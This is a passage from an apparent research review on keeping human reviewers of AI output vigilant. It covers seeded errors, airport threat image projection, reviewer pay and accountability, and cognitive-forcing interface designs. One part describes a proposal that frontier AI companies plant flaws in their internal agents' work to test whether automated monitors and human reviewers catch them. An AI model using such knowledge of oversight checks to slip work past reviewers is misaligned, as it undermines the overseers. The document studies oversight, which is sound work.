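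Skill mattered as well. In five cases, participants had the revealing evidence in front of them but didn't recognize what it meant. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects, while the six beginners resolved 17%. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more, which sounds like saving effort. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't measure intrinsic motivation, so their results can't show how many misses came from a lack of it.

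After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the second round, they resolved 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks were better targeted. One participant had started to suspect "a trap in the questions".

A visible failure seems to have had a similar but briefer effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. If the pattern is real, an employer who tests reviewers just after an obvious failure will overestimate how well they usually catch defects.

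*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial tasks, and this experiment is open to the same criticism. Participants also resolved anywhere from 8% to 75% of silent defects depending on the task, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

### Signals in the review record

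Time spent on a task is an imperfect measure of scrutiny. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time went to fixing the defect. Shorter review times can also mislead, since the mammogram readers sped up by a quarter and still found as many cancers.

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that students who looked at code suggestions longer on average accepted fewer wrong ones, but the correlation was weak (−0.26). The 55 students used a tool that suggested one line at a time and occasionally offered a wrong one without warning, such as a line that counted down when the program needed to count up. Students who accepted more suggestions with a single keypress accepted far more of the wrong ones (a correlation of 0.73), though this is partly automatic, because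 anyone who accepts everything will accept the wrong lines too. Students could also repair a wrong line after accepting it, and those who accepted more wrong lines did only slightly worse on the programming task.

Review time is more useful when an employer compares it with the difficulty of the output. A person who reads everything will usually take longer over a ten-page report than over a one-line answer, while someone who clicks through will take about the same time over both. Most adults need at least two minutes to read 600 words, so a reviewer who approves a 600-word answer after 20 seconds can't have read it all. A long review time is much weaker evidence, since the reviewer may have taken a break.

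Sensors don't solve this problem. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses and their heart and breathing with a watch. The heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish tasks where participants resolved the defect from tasks where they missed it. Eye movements did at first, but the differences faded or reversed when the researchers compared the same person's successes and failures. Pauses in typing worked better. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they resolved the defect, and 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading during the pauses. But someone the researchers had interviewed earlier described scrolling through YouTube while an agent worked, and a record of keystrokes wouldn't distinguish that from reading.

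Like the approval rate, the disagreement rate is a poor sign of scrutiny, because it falls when the AI improves, when the reviewer demands stronger evidence before objecting, and when the reviewer stops reading. The kinds of output the reviewer objects to matter more. A reviewer who reads should object more often to the kinds known to go wrong, while one who rejects a few outputs at random to look diligent will object to all kinds equally often.

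Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 for silent defects that participants caught and 3.5 for those they missed. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves as more thorough on the one they caught. But people who generally rated themselves highly weren't clearly more thorough than others. A rating can therefore show that a reviewer is being less careful than usual, but it's a poor way to compare two reviewers. Participants also gave the rating after the task, when those who had found a defect already knew that their checking had worked. Once an employer uses such ratings to judge people, reviewers have a reason to inflate their scores.

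Written reasons help if they are specific enough for someone else to check. A reviewer who writes that a charge and an equal refund left a balance of zero has described a test that could have failed. The comment "looks correct" gives no one anything to check, and a chatbot can easily produce a longer comment that is just as empty. Specific reasons can still address the wrong problem. In five of the silent-defect cases, participants tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the one in the code.

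Having a second person review the same outputs lets us estimate the first reviewer's catch rate without an answer key. Suppose Anna finds 12 real errors in a batch, Ben finds ten, and eight of these are the same. Anna caught eight of the ten errors Ben found, which suggests that her catch rate is 80%. This works only if the two miss errors independently. If both found the easy errors and missed the subtle ones, the estimate is too high. For example, if the batch contained 20 errors, Anna caught only 60% of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites research by Wolfe and colleagues in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first.

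### Planting errors in the queue

Seeded errors avoid the main difficulty with all of these signals, because the employer knows in advance which outputs are wrong. A basic version works like this:

1. List the kinds of error that the AI really makes.
2. Put one of them into a copy of an ordinary output.
3. Ask people who won't be tested to confirm that the error is real and matters.
4. Mix the altered outputs at random into the queue, along with some that experts have confirmed to be correct.
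5. Record what the reviewer does, then withdraw the altered output before anyone uses it or trains a model on it.
6. Calculate the catch rate from the seeded errors and the false alarm rate from the confirmed correct outputs.

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error, which is why the correct outputs are necessary.

Recent tests of AI reviewers give some guidance on how to make the errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) needed 100 good errors in scientific papers, which required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, the deleted sentence explained how the main measure was calculated. For *Tampered ML* (2026), people compared an original experiment with an altered one and chose the sounder design. Only then did they learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that most systems caught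 more errors when the errors were more blatant. Human reviewers presumably do too, so an employer can produce almost any catch rate by choosing how obvious the errors are.

### What airports have learned

Airport security has used this method the longest. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button when something looks suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

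Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. A screener's score became minimally reliable after about 100 projected images, if the images weren't too easy. At that level, about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, and the rest was chance.

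They recommend a reliability of at least 80%, and ideally over 90%, if a score has consequences for the individual. The standard formula for the effect of a longer test is

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the old reliability and k is how many times longer the test is. Going from 70% to 80% takes about 1.7 times as many images, or 171, and reaching 90% takes about 386.

A reviewer who checks 50 AI outputs a day, 3% of them seeded with deliberate errors, would need about three months to see 100 seeded errors and more than five months to see 171. The reviewer's motivation could change in that time, so seeded errors work better for tracking a whole team than for noticing that one person has begun to lose interest.

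Seeded errors can also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 projected images. After the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the images, 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners might therefore learn to spot bad projections instead of weapons. Someone reviewing AI output could similarly learn to spot planted sentences by their mismatched style.

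Even so, the scores are some guide to how well screeners detect real threats. Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better scores on the projected images were more likely to pass the tests. An employer of people who review AI output could similarly compare their scores on seeded errors with the real errors found later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether each defect in AI-generated work was found during review, after review or once the work was in use. If reviewers catch most of the seeded errors but many real ones turn up later, the seeded errors are probably too easy or of the wrong kind.

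### Seeding changes what it measures

Seeding errors also makes them more common, which counteracts the low-prevalence effect. If an employer adds 30 errors to 1,000 outputs that already contain 20, the share of outputs with an error rises from 2% to nearly 5%. Reviewers may then catch more real errors than they would in an ordinary queue. That's good for safety, but the measured catch rate no longer applies to work without seeding.

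Chen and Howe describe later work in which Wolfe and colleagues used this effect deliberately. People searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a threat, without learning whether they were right. Ten bursts of 40 bags interrupted this search. Half of these bags contained a threat, and people got feedback on them. They then missed rare threats no more often than frequent ones. They also raised more false alarms, so they had become readier to report a threat but not clearly better at recognizing one. Later studies of airport screeners and of people who check cervical samples found that recognition improved too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes the greater readiness as lasting into the next stretch of rare targets, though Chen and Howe note that it fades within a few dozen images.

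*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that scattering the extra targets through the task worked about as well as presenting them in a burst. Students looking for a letter T among similar shapes caught more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment, where students looked for either a T or an O, extra targets of only one kind made them no better at finding the other. Similarly, reviewers who see only seeded arithmetic mistakes might get better at spotting those but no better at noticing that an AI has invented a source.

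Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra targets, as a hospital would have to tell its radiologists. The extra targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, participants found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Overall, they were not clearly better at telling targets from harmless shapes than pairs of people working without extra targets.

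### How many seeded errors are enough?

A comparison of two groups needs more seeded errors than one might expect. For the usual standard, a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is, the number per group is

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² ÷ (a − b)²

where a and b are the two catch rates and m is their average. For 80% and 60%, this gives (1.27 + 0.53)² ÷ 0.04, or about 81. The last column of the table shows how many outputs each group must review if 3% contain a seeded error.

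| Catch rates to tell apart | Seeded errors per group | Outputs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 22 | about 730 |
| 80% and 60% | 81 | 2,700 |
| 80% and 70% | 293 | about 9,800 |
| 60% and 56% | about 2,400 | about 80,000 |

The last row matches the earlier rough estimate of how much a reviewer with below-average motivation might lose. If motivation has an effect that size, most employers couldn't detect it. The formula also assumes that each result is independent. Eighty-one seeded errors spread over only five reviewers give less information than the formula assumes, because one careless person can produce many of the misses.

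AI companies would face an extreme form of this problem. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that these companies plant flaws in the work of their internal AI agents and report how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Companies have let outsiders test the monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. At Anthropic, staff read about 50 records of agents' work a week. If 3% of these contained a planted flaw, collecting 81 results would take about a year. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate real detection rates, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

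### Surveillance or feedback?

A seeded error can show a reviewer that looking closely works. When real errors are rare, a few seeded ones with prompt feedback could give reviewers a sense of competence that the job otherwise lacks. Riz à Porta and colleagues make this argument about airport screening. Becker and colleagues cite research finding that screeners found their work more engaging when threat images were projected into their scans, and that airports that had adopted the system detected more threats.

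*Threat Image Projection*, from the US agency responsible for airport screening, presented the same system both as a way to keep officers attentive and as a test of each officer. Many European screeners who score below the minimum must retrain and pass an exam before returning to the X-ray machine, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores. An employer might seed errors in AI output to find out whether reviewers have lost interest, but reviewers who feel controlled by this could lose interest because of it.

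The experiments don't settle which effect is stronger. In one, Becker and colleagues gave some students feedback on the extra targets and others none. Students with feedback found 75% of the real targets, compared with 68% for the rest. The researchers couldn't tell whether feedback motivated the students or just pointed out targets they would otherwise have overlooked. The gap was not clearly larger in the part of the task with extra targets than in the part without, so the two groups may have differed for some other reason. A more direct test would give two teams the same seeded errors, show the results only to the reviewer in one team and to both the reviewer and the manager in the other, and ask both teams whether the errors felt like help or a trap.

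### Showing that motivation is the cause

A falling catch rate on seeded errors shows that reviewers are missing more of them, but not why. To attribute the decline to fading motivation, researchers would have to measure motivation separately and test other explanations in the same reviewers.

| What to measure | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Why reviewers say they check, asked several times | Whether interest or a sense of purpose fell before the catch rate did |
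| Useful checks that nobody required | Whether reviewers still make an effort of their own accord |
| A short test in which they know that errors are present | Whether they have lost skill |
| Their guess at the AI's error rate | Whether they have come to trust it too much |
| Catch rate early and late in a shift | Whether their attention is tiring |

The test with known errors is especially useful. Suppose a reviewer finds 85% of the test's errors in both January and June, but the share of errors they catch in the ordinary queue drops from 80% to 55%. The reviewer can still find errors, so the problem must be attention, expectations or willingness. If both figures drop, lost skill is a more likely cause.

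Questionnaires should ask reviewers why they check the output, because reviewers are poor judges of whether they have checked it well. The questionnaires should also be confidential, because someone who fears for their job is unlikely to tell an employer that the work has become pointless.

Voluntary checking is closer to what Deci measured when he left students alone with their puzzles. An employer could make a source document or an extra test available without requiring it, and record who uses it. But only checks that could expose an error should count, because how often people check doesn't show how well they check. Dissanayake's participants did extra checking in 92% of silent-defect cases in the first round and 91% in the second, while the share they resolved nearly doubled.

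Reviewers sometimes do extra work for reasons other than enthusiasm. In the study by Faas and colleagues, most of the people who went through the AI's grades one by one thought the job was ordinary grading. Others may check more because they feel guilty or expect a planted error, so the record of extra checks should be read alongside the questionnaire answers.

The strongest evidence would come from an experiment that deliberately changed reviewers' motivation, for instance by regularly telling half of them what happened to the errors they caught. These updates shouldn't reveal what typical errors look like, because that would also teach the reviewers to find more. Motivation would be the most likely cause of any improvement if those reviewers first reported a stronger sense of purpose, then did more useful extra checks, and finally caught more seeded errors, while their skill and their estimates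 of the error rate stayed the same.

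## Should reviewers be paid or watched more closely for the errors they find?

An employer who can measure a reviewer's catch rate can pay for it or hold the reviewer accountable for it. The classic experiments on crowding out suggest that this could backfire, but they used tasks such as puzzles, drawing and collecting for charity. Experiments on proofreading, auditing and peer review are more relevant because those jobs involve looking for faults in someone else's work, though none of these experiments involved errors in AI output.

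### Bonuses for proofreaders

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread short articles for 50 cents each. The researchers had planted 20 typos in every article. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. On average, they caught 1.3 more typos than workers who weren't told about a bonus, which raised the catch rate by 6.5 percentage points.

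Paying everyone the extra dollar, whatever they found, worked equally well but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. Ho and colleagues think workers took more care because they had more to lose. Employers on the site can reject poor work, which leaves the worker with no pay and a worse reputation. Workers who were guaranteed their 50 cents if they found at least one typo caught 1.5 fewer typos than workers without this guarantee.

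That could mean a little insecurity makes people more careful, but the guarantee also suggested that one typo was enough. In a follow-up experiment, workers with a target of five typos caught 1.9 fewer than workers who had to find 25% of what others found, even though 25% of 20 typos is also five. People may treat a low target as a sign of how much care the employer wants.

A five-cent bonus had little effect, as did a target of 100%, perhaps because some workers gave up on reaching it. Bonuses also improved performance at spotting differences between pairs of images, but not at transcribing handwriting or heavily accented speech. Without a bonus, workers got only about 75% of the spoken words right, so they had plenty of room to improve, but trying harder didn't help. Each extra minute proofreaders spent was associated with 0.42 more typos found, while transcribers' accuracy was unrelated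 to the time they spent.

Ho and colleagues suggest running a small trial at flat pay before offering a bonus, to see whether people who take longer do better. They probably would when checking an AI's citations against the sources, but might not when judging a medical answer without medical training.

The experiment provides little evidence about crowding out over time, because each worker did one short task and probably had little interest in proofreading to begin with. The researchers also counted only real typos, so workers lost nothing by "correcting" words that were already right.

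### What a bounty buys

The proofreaders had 20 typos to find in a page or two. Errors in AI output can be much rarer. Suppose 2% of outputs contain an error, a careful check finds it 70% of the time, and the employer pays $10 for each error found. For each output checked, the reviewer can expect

0.02 × 0.70 × $10 = $0.14

If a check takes two minutes, the bounty adds $4.20 an hour, but that falls to 42 cents an hour if the AI improves until only 0.2% of outputs contain an error.

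Bounty payments are also erratic. A reviewer who carefully checks 50 outputs in a day has a 49% chance of finding no errors and earning nothing extra. On such a day, a colleague who approves all 50 unread earns the same and finishes sooner.

False alarms are another problem. If reviewers aren't charged for mistaken objections, they can object to every output without reading it and collect $10 for each of the 2% that turn out to be wrong. This earns an average of 20 cents per output, more than careful checking does. The employer could charge for false alarms. The table below shows the results, assuming that a careful reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of correct outputs.

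| Charge per false alarm | Careful checking earns, per output | Objecting to everything earns, per output | Objecting pays if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 cents | 20 cents | 0% |
| 20 cents | 13 cents | Less than 1 cent | 2% |
| $1 | 9 cents | −78 cents | 9% |
| $3 | About −1 cent | −$2.74 | 23% |

A charge of 20 cents makes blind objections almost worthless and barely affects the careful reviewer. At $3, the careful reviewer loses money on average and has a reason to keep quiet about an output with a one in five chance of being wrong. The employer would want to hear about that output if the error could be dangerous. Someone also has to settle every objection, and the careful reviewer raises 63 in 1,000 outputs, but only 14 are right.

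### Careful checks that find nothing

Auditors already work under something like a bounty, though they earn good evaluations instead of cash. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* summarizes a 2016 study by Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart, who asked supervisors to evaluate an auditor's extra investigation. The auditor did the same appropriate work in every version, but supervisors gave lower ratings when it uncovered no misstatement. Researchers replicated this result in another paper with the same title. They also tried to reduce the penalty, but failed.

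Auditors' extra checks take time, push audits over budget and annoy clients, and most warning signs turn out to have an innocent explanation. But auditors can't know in advance which ones do, so an employer who gives credit only for checks that find a problem discourages auditors from following up on warning signs.

One possible remedy is to reward sensible checks that find nothing. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tried this in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* with 112 auditors, who averaged almost three years' experience. About a quarter of them had never found a material misstatement, so a bonus for finding one would have paid them nothing so far.

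The auditors read a case in which they had done extra checks that found nothing, went over budget and caused friction with the client. Half learned that their manager had rated this work above expectations, and the other half learned that it had met expectations. They then examined a company whose sales had supposedly grown by 9% while other figures, such as its number of customers, had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%.

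When the fall was 41%, 70% of the unrewarded auditors wanted to investigate further, but only 44% of the rewarded ones did. The rewarded auditors had noticed the contradiction but were less willing to act on it or tell their manager. They didn't expect to be praised for such work twice, and seem to have decided not to risk the credit they had already earned.

The reward didn't change how motivated the auditors said they were to be skeptical, so this isn't crowding out in Deci's sense. The evidence is also weaker than the gap between 70% and 44% suggests. Each version of the case had only about 18 auditors with the reward and 18 without, so the gap could be due to chance. Across all three versions, rewarded and unrewarded auditors wanted to investigate about equally often. The researchers rely more on a statistical link. Rewarded auditors thought they would rank higher among their peers, and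 auditors who thought so were less likely to investigate.

NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes two experiments added in the published version. In one, graduate accounting students weren't surprised by the reward and became more likely to follow up warning signs, while practising auditors again became less likely to. In the other, students investigated more when they heard that their supervisor consistently supported such checks. So auditors seem to learn their negative response to the reward from firms that rarely reward checks that find nothing.

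In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) also found that consistent rewards made practising auditors more skeptical. The auditors in their experiment had to decide whether to follow up warnings from data-analysis software. The rewards didn't help when the software raised too many false alarms. Rewards could also fail to help reviewers of AI output if their employer directs their attention with an automated check that raises too many false alarms.

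### Paying people who used to review for free

Scientists usually review one another's papers without pay, so if payment makes people less careful, the effect should appear in peer review. In *Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?*, Bravo, Squazzoni and Takács tested this with 136 students in an investment game. An "editor" sent money to an "author", the experimenters tripled it, and the author chose how much to return. In most versions, a "reviewer" then rated the author's behavior for the next editor.

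On the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, cooperation averaged 0.63 with unpaid reviewers, 0.54 when reviewers got a fixed fee, and 0.50 with no reviewers. Reviewers on a fixed fee were easier to please. When reviewers earned as much as the editor did, cooperation started at 0.64 but fell to 0.56 in the second half of the game. With unpaid reviewers, it rose from 0.60 to 0.67.

These results fit the idea that pay turns a duty into a transaction. But the reviewers saw how much the author had returned, so the game tested how strict they were rather than how closely they looked. The researchers also tried each payment scheme on a single group of 27 students who played with one another, so one group's habits could account for much of the difference.

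Real journals have had better results. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, reports a trial in which a medical journal offered reviewers $250 in alternating two-week periods. Of the invitations with an offer, 49.8% led to a completed review, compared with 42.2% of the others, and the reviews arrived about a day sooner. Editors rated the two groups' reviews about equal in quality. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference abstract on the trial, gives a median score of 75 out of 100 for both groups and estimates that paying every reviewer would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

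The journal *Biology Open* pays reviewers £220 per paper, but only if the review is on time and good enough. In 2025, papers under this scheme got a first decision in 5.5 working days on average, compared with 37.7 for papers reviewed in the usual way, according to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*. Editors also gave low scores to fewer of the paid reviews.

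In *Biology Open 2025*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Gorelick (2026), argues that a steady acceptance rate of 33 to 35% shows that standards didn't slip. But an acceptance rate is as weak a sign of scrutiny as any other approval rate, and the journal didn't assign papers to the two systems at random. Still, neither journal saw the loss of quality we would expect from the investment game. Pay mostly made reviewers faster and more willing to review, but nobody counted the errors they missed.

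### Answering for the method or the result

Employers can also make reviewers explain themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how people judge and choose when they must answer to someone else. Researchers distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a judgment, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for how it turned out. They have mostly favored process accountability because they worry that pressure for results makes people anxious and less thorough, and think that having to explain one's method encourages deliberate thought.

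How reviewers are held accountable matters a great deal. Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes experiments in which Tetlock made people answer to someone whose opinions they knew. These people moved towards those opinions and thought no harder. People who didn't know the other person's opinions thought in more complex ways and seemed to anticipate objections. Raters scored on their agreement with colleagues are more like the first group. In another of Tetlock's studies, accountability helped only people who knew about it before they saw the evidence, so announcing an audit after the review probably comes too late. Tetlock told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

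Later work makes a stronger case for judging people by results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament, with questions such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. People held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than people held accountable for following good forecasting practice, and the gap grew over time. But those held accountable for their method shared knowledge that was more useful to other forecasters.

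The forecasters eventually found out whether they had been right. A developer who approves faulty code may find out too, when the program breaks, but a rater who approves a false answer usually won't. Without seeded errors, an employer who judges that rater by results is mostly judging the few mistakes that someone happens to discover.

Judging the method also takes work, because someone has to read the reviewer's evidence. Suppose skipping a check saves the reviewer effort worth 10 cents, and the employer inspects the evidence for one output in 20. A reviewer who cares only about money will skip the check unless the penalty for being caught is more than $2. A reviewer who accepts the purpose of the work needs less of a threat to do the check, and might resent the threat of this penalty.

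### When an AI does the judging

Employers may also be tempted to let AI evaluate their reviewers. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, recruited 1,491 volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food charity and told them that either people or an AI would rate their messages. Some volunteers also earned a cent for each rating point out of 100, plus $10 if they wrote one of the 20 best messages.

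AI evaluation reduced writing time by 11 to 14% among volunteers who were less committed to fighting food shortages. It had no detectable effect on the more committed ones. The researchers measured commitment by asking how much priority the government should give to food shortages, so their measure is closer to internalized motivation than to enjoyment of writing.

Volunteers doubted that the AI could recognize a good message, and this doubt statistically explained about a quarter of the lost effort. Telling them that the AI had instructions to look for sympathetic and relatable messages, as a person might, didn't help.

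Performance pay increased writing time by about 42 seconds, or 14%, when people did the rating. It didn't reduce the effort volunteers put into an optional extra task. A week later, among volunteers who had been rated by people, those who had been paid spent slightly longer on a new, unpaid task than those who hadn't, though the difference could be chance. This follow-up is close to Deci's original test of what happens when the money stops, and it shows no crowding out.

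But pay didn't cancel the effect of AI evaluation, which reduced the time the less committed volunteers spent writing by about 40 seconds with pay and 36 without. The extra time people spent when paid didn't clearly improve their messages either. They were writing rather than reviewing, but a reviewer might also spend longer on an output without finding more errors.

### Work that nobody sees

Fahn and Li, in an essay for a research centre at the University of Hong Kong, argue that incentives have already damaged checking because firms reward the documents, slides and analyses that managers can see. AI makes these quick to produce, while checking them remains slow and mostly invisible. People who skimp on checking are responding sensibly to how their employer rewards them. Fahn and Li want firms to promote people for catching subtle errors or challenging plausible but wrong conclusions.

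The essay gives no data, but arithmetic supports its argument. A rater who earns 20 cents per output makes $6 an hour by spending two minutes on each, and $48 an hour by spending 15 seconds. Adding the $10 bounty from the earlier example raises the careful rater's pay to only $10.20 an hour. Paying for the rater's time would encourage scrutiny more than adding a bounty to a piece rate.

This is consistent with the view that incentives can spoil care. A reviewer with a quota already has an incentive to work fast. Removing the quota gives the reviewer more freedom and means they lose less by working carefully, so self-determination theory and Fahn and Li's argument both support it.

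Their proposal to promote people for catches is harder to defend because it has the same flaw as a bounty. Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation's *The Verification Shift* (2026), which Fahn wrote with Jie Gong, recommends that firms hold reviewers accountable when missed errors later cause rework, complaints or audit failures. That would at least discourage reviewers from approving everything unread. But careful reviewers will also miss some errors, so firms would need to judge whether the check was reasonable at the time.

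### Raters and auditors

For raters, the evidence favors pay that covers the time a proper check takes, plus a bonus for accuracy where extra effort improves the work. The bonus should be large enough to notice, have a reachable target, and account for false alarms. Crowding out seems a small risk for people who took the job for the money, although the experiments were too short to rule out a slow loss of care. Human evaluators may also be worth their cost when raters feel little commitment to the work, if the result for fundraising messages also holds for rating.

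For professional auditors, the evidence favors supervisors who consistently give credit for well-chosen checks, including those that find nothing, and who budget time for them. This evidence comes largely from imagined cases and partly from students, so it is weaker than the evidence on bonuses for proofreaders. An occasional prize for a good catch looks like a poor choice because it rewards luck and leaves most careful work unrewarded. Radiologists and developers who check AI output are probably more like auditors than raters, since they have a salary, a reputation and a supervisor whose reactions they learn to predict.

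## Which task designs keep scrutiny real?

Besides offering bonuses for finding errors, employers can change reviewers' queues, what they see on screen and how their working day is organized. Researchers have tested a few such changes in experiments, mostly ones that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. The case for others, such as rotating reviewers between tasks, rests on theory and on studies of other kinds of work.

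The fullest list of ideas comes from the workshops where people checked an AI's grading of student answers. Participants, in four groups of three, discussed what they had needed and made paper models of better software. Faas and colleagues combined the results with the SMART model to produce 12 considerations for designers.

| Feature of good work | Considerations | An example from the workshops |
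|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied skills; a meaningful contribution | A separate area for students on the edge of failing |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's own role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each type of exercise |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing; choice of method | Ways to sort answers or save them for later |
| Relational | Contact with colleagues, with the people affected, and with the AI | A "Board of Shame" for odd or funny student answers |
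| Tolerable | A manageable load; no conflict between roles | Asking the AI to grade again instead of regrading by hand |

Nobody in the workshops tested whether these proposals help reviewers catch more errors, and some could do harm. One group turned the AI into a penguin that danced or smiled at good answers, but Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like or likeable AI may bias the people who oversee it. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade so that reviewers wouldn't feel they had to regrade everything, but then the record doesn't show whether anyone checked a given grade.

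### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. An employer can hide the answer until reviewers have recorded their own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people stop and think before they can continue. It is meant to counter both misplaced trust and the temptation to save effort, because reviewers have already done some of the work when the AI's answer appears.

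*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 online workers. They looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

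When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the forcing designs. But people with no AI picked it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. Across all the meals, forcing barely changed accuracy (57% instead of 56%). The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a simple delay.

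People handled the AI's mistakes best in the designs they liked and trusted least. An employer who chooses software by asking reviewers what they prefer could therefore choose a design in which they handle mistakes worse. But the gap in average liking was small (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5) and could be chance. People may also have liked the AI less because they caught it making mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard. That holds for the whole task, which included finding the best substitute. But both groups made similar gains in spotting the ingredient that the AI had missed, which is closer to catching an error. Accuracy rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. Only the people who enjoy thinking liked the forcing designs less, so compulsory steps may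 annoy the reviewers who are most interested in the job.

Assessing a case before consulting the AI did not clearly help experts. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 American doctors, compared doctors who assessed a case before consulting a version of GPT-4 with doctors who could use it from the start. The first group scored 82% on average and the second 85%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who used the AI from the start scored about nine percentage points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it was usually the right choice. Reviewers need to catch the cases where the AI is wrong, and the trial's scores don't show how often the doctors did.

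In the trial, doctors who judged first pasted their own answers into the AI, and the researchers saw signs that its analysis then leaned towards those answers. The analysis was meant to be independent of the doctor's, which requires that each be completed without access to the other.

Reviewers who record their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice can still be swayed by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate alone and then again with AI advice. For the same first estimate, the final estimate was about 4.4 points higher when the AI's figure was ten points higher. Experts moved towards the AI's figure whether or not this made them more accurate, and they seemed to move further under time stress.

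The main drawback of judging first is that it takes longer. Doctors who did so took about 15% longer per case once Everett and colleagues excluded participants who hadn't followed the procedure. Reviewers can also type anything to reveal the AI's answer, or become attached to a bad first guess. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, their evidence and their confidence before they see the AI's view, but leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or entrenches mistakes. Writing a 50-page report just to check one is impractical. A reviewer could instead first list two or three things that a good report should contain, though nobody seems to have tested this.

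### Questions, warnings and labels

Employers can also ask reviewers questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

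The people who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered "what if" questions accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically clear, so the experiment doesn't show that either question works better than no question. In the paper's adjusted analysis, feedback was less accurate with the assumptions question than with none, which contradicts the paper's averages and may reflect reversed coding. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, another sign that reviewers' opinions of a design are a poor guide to how well it works.

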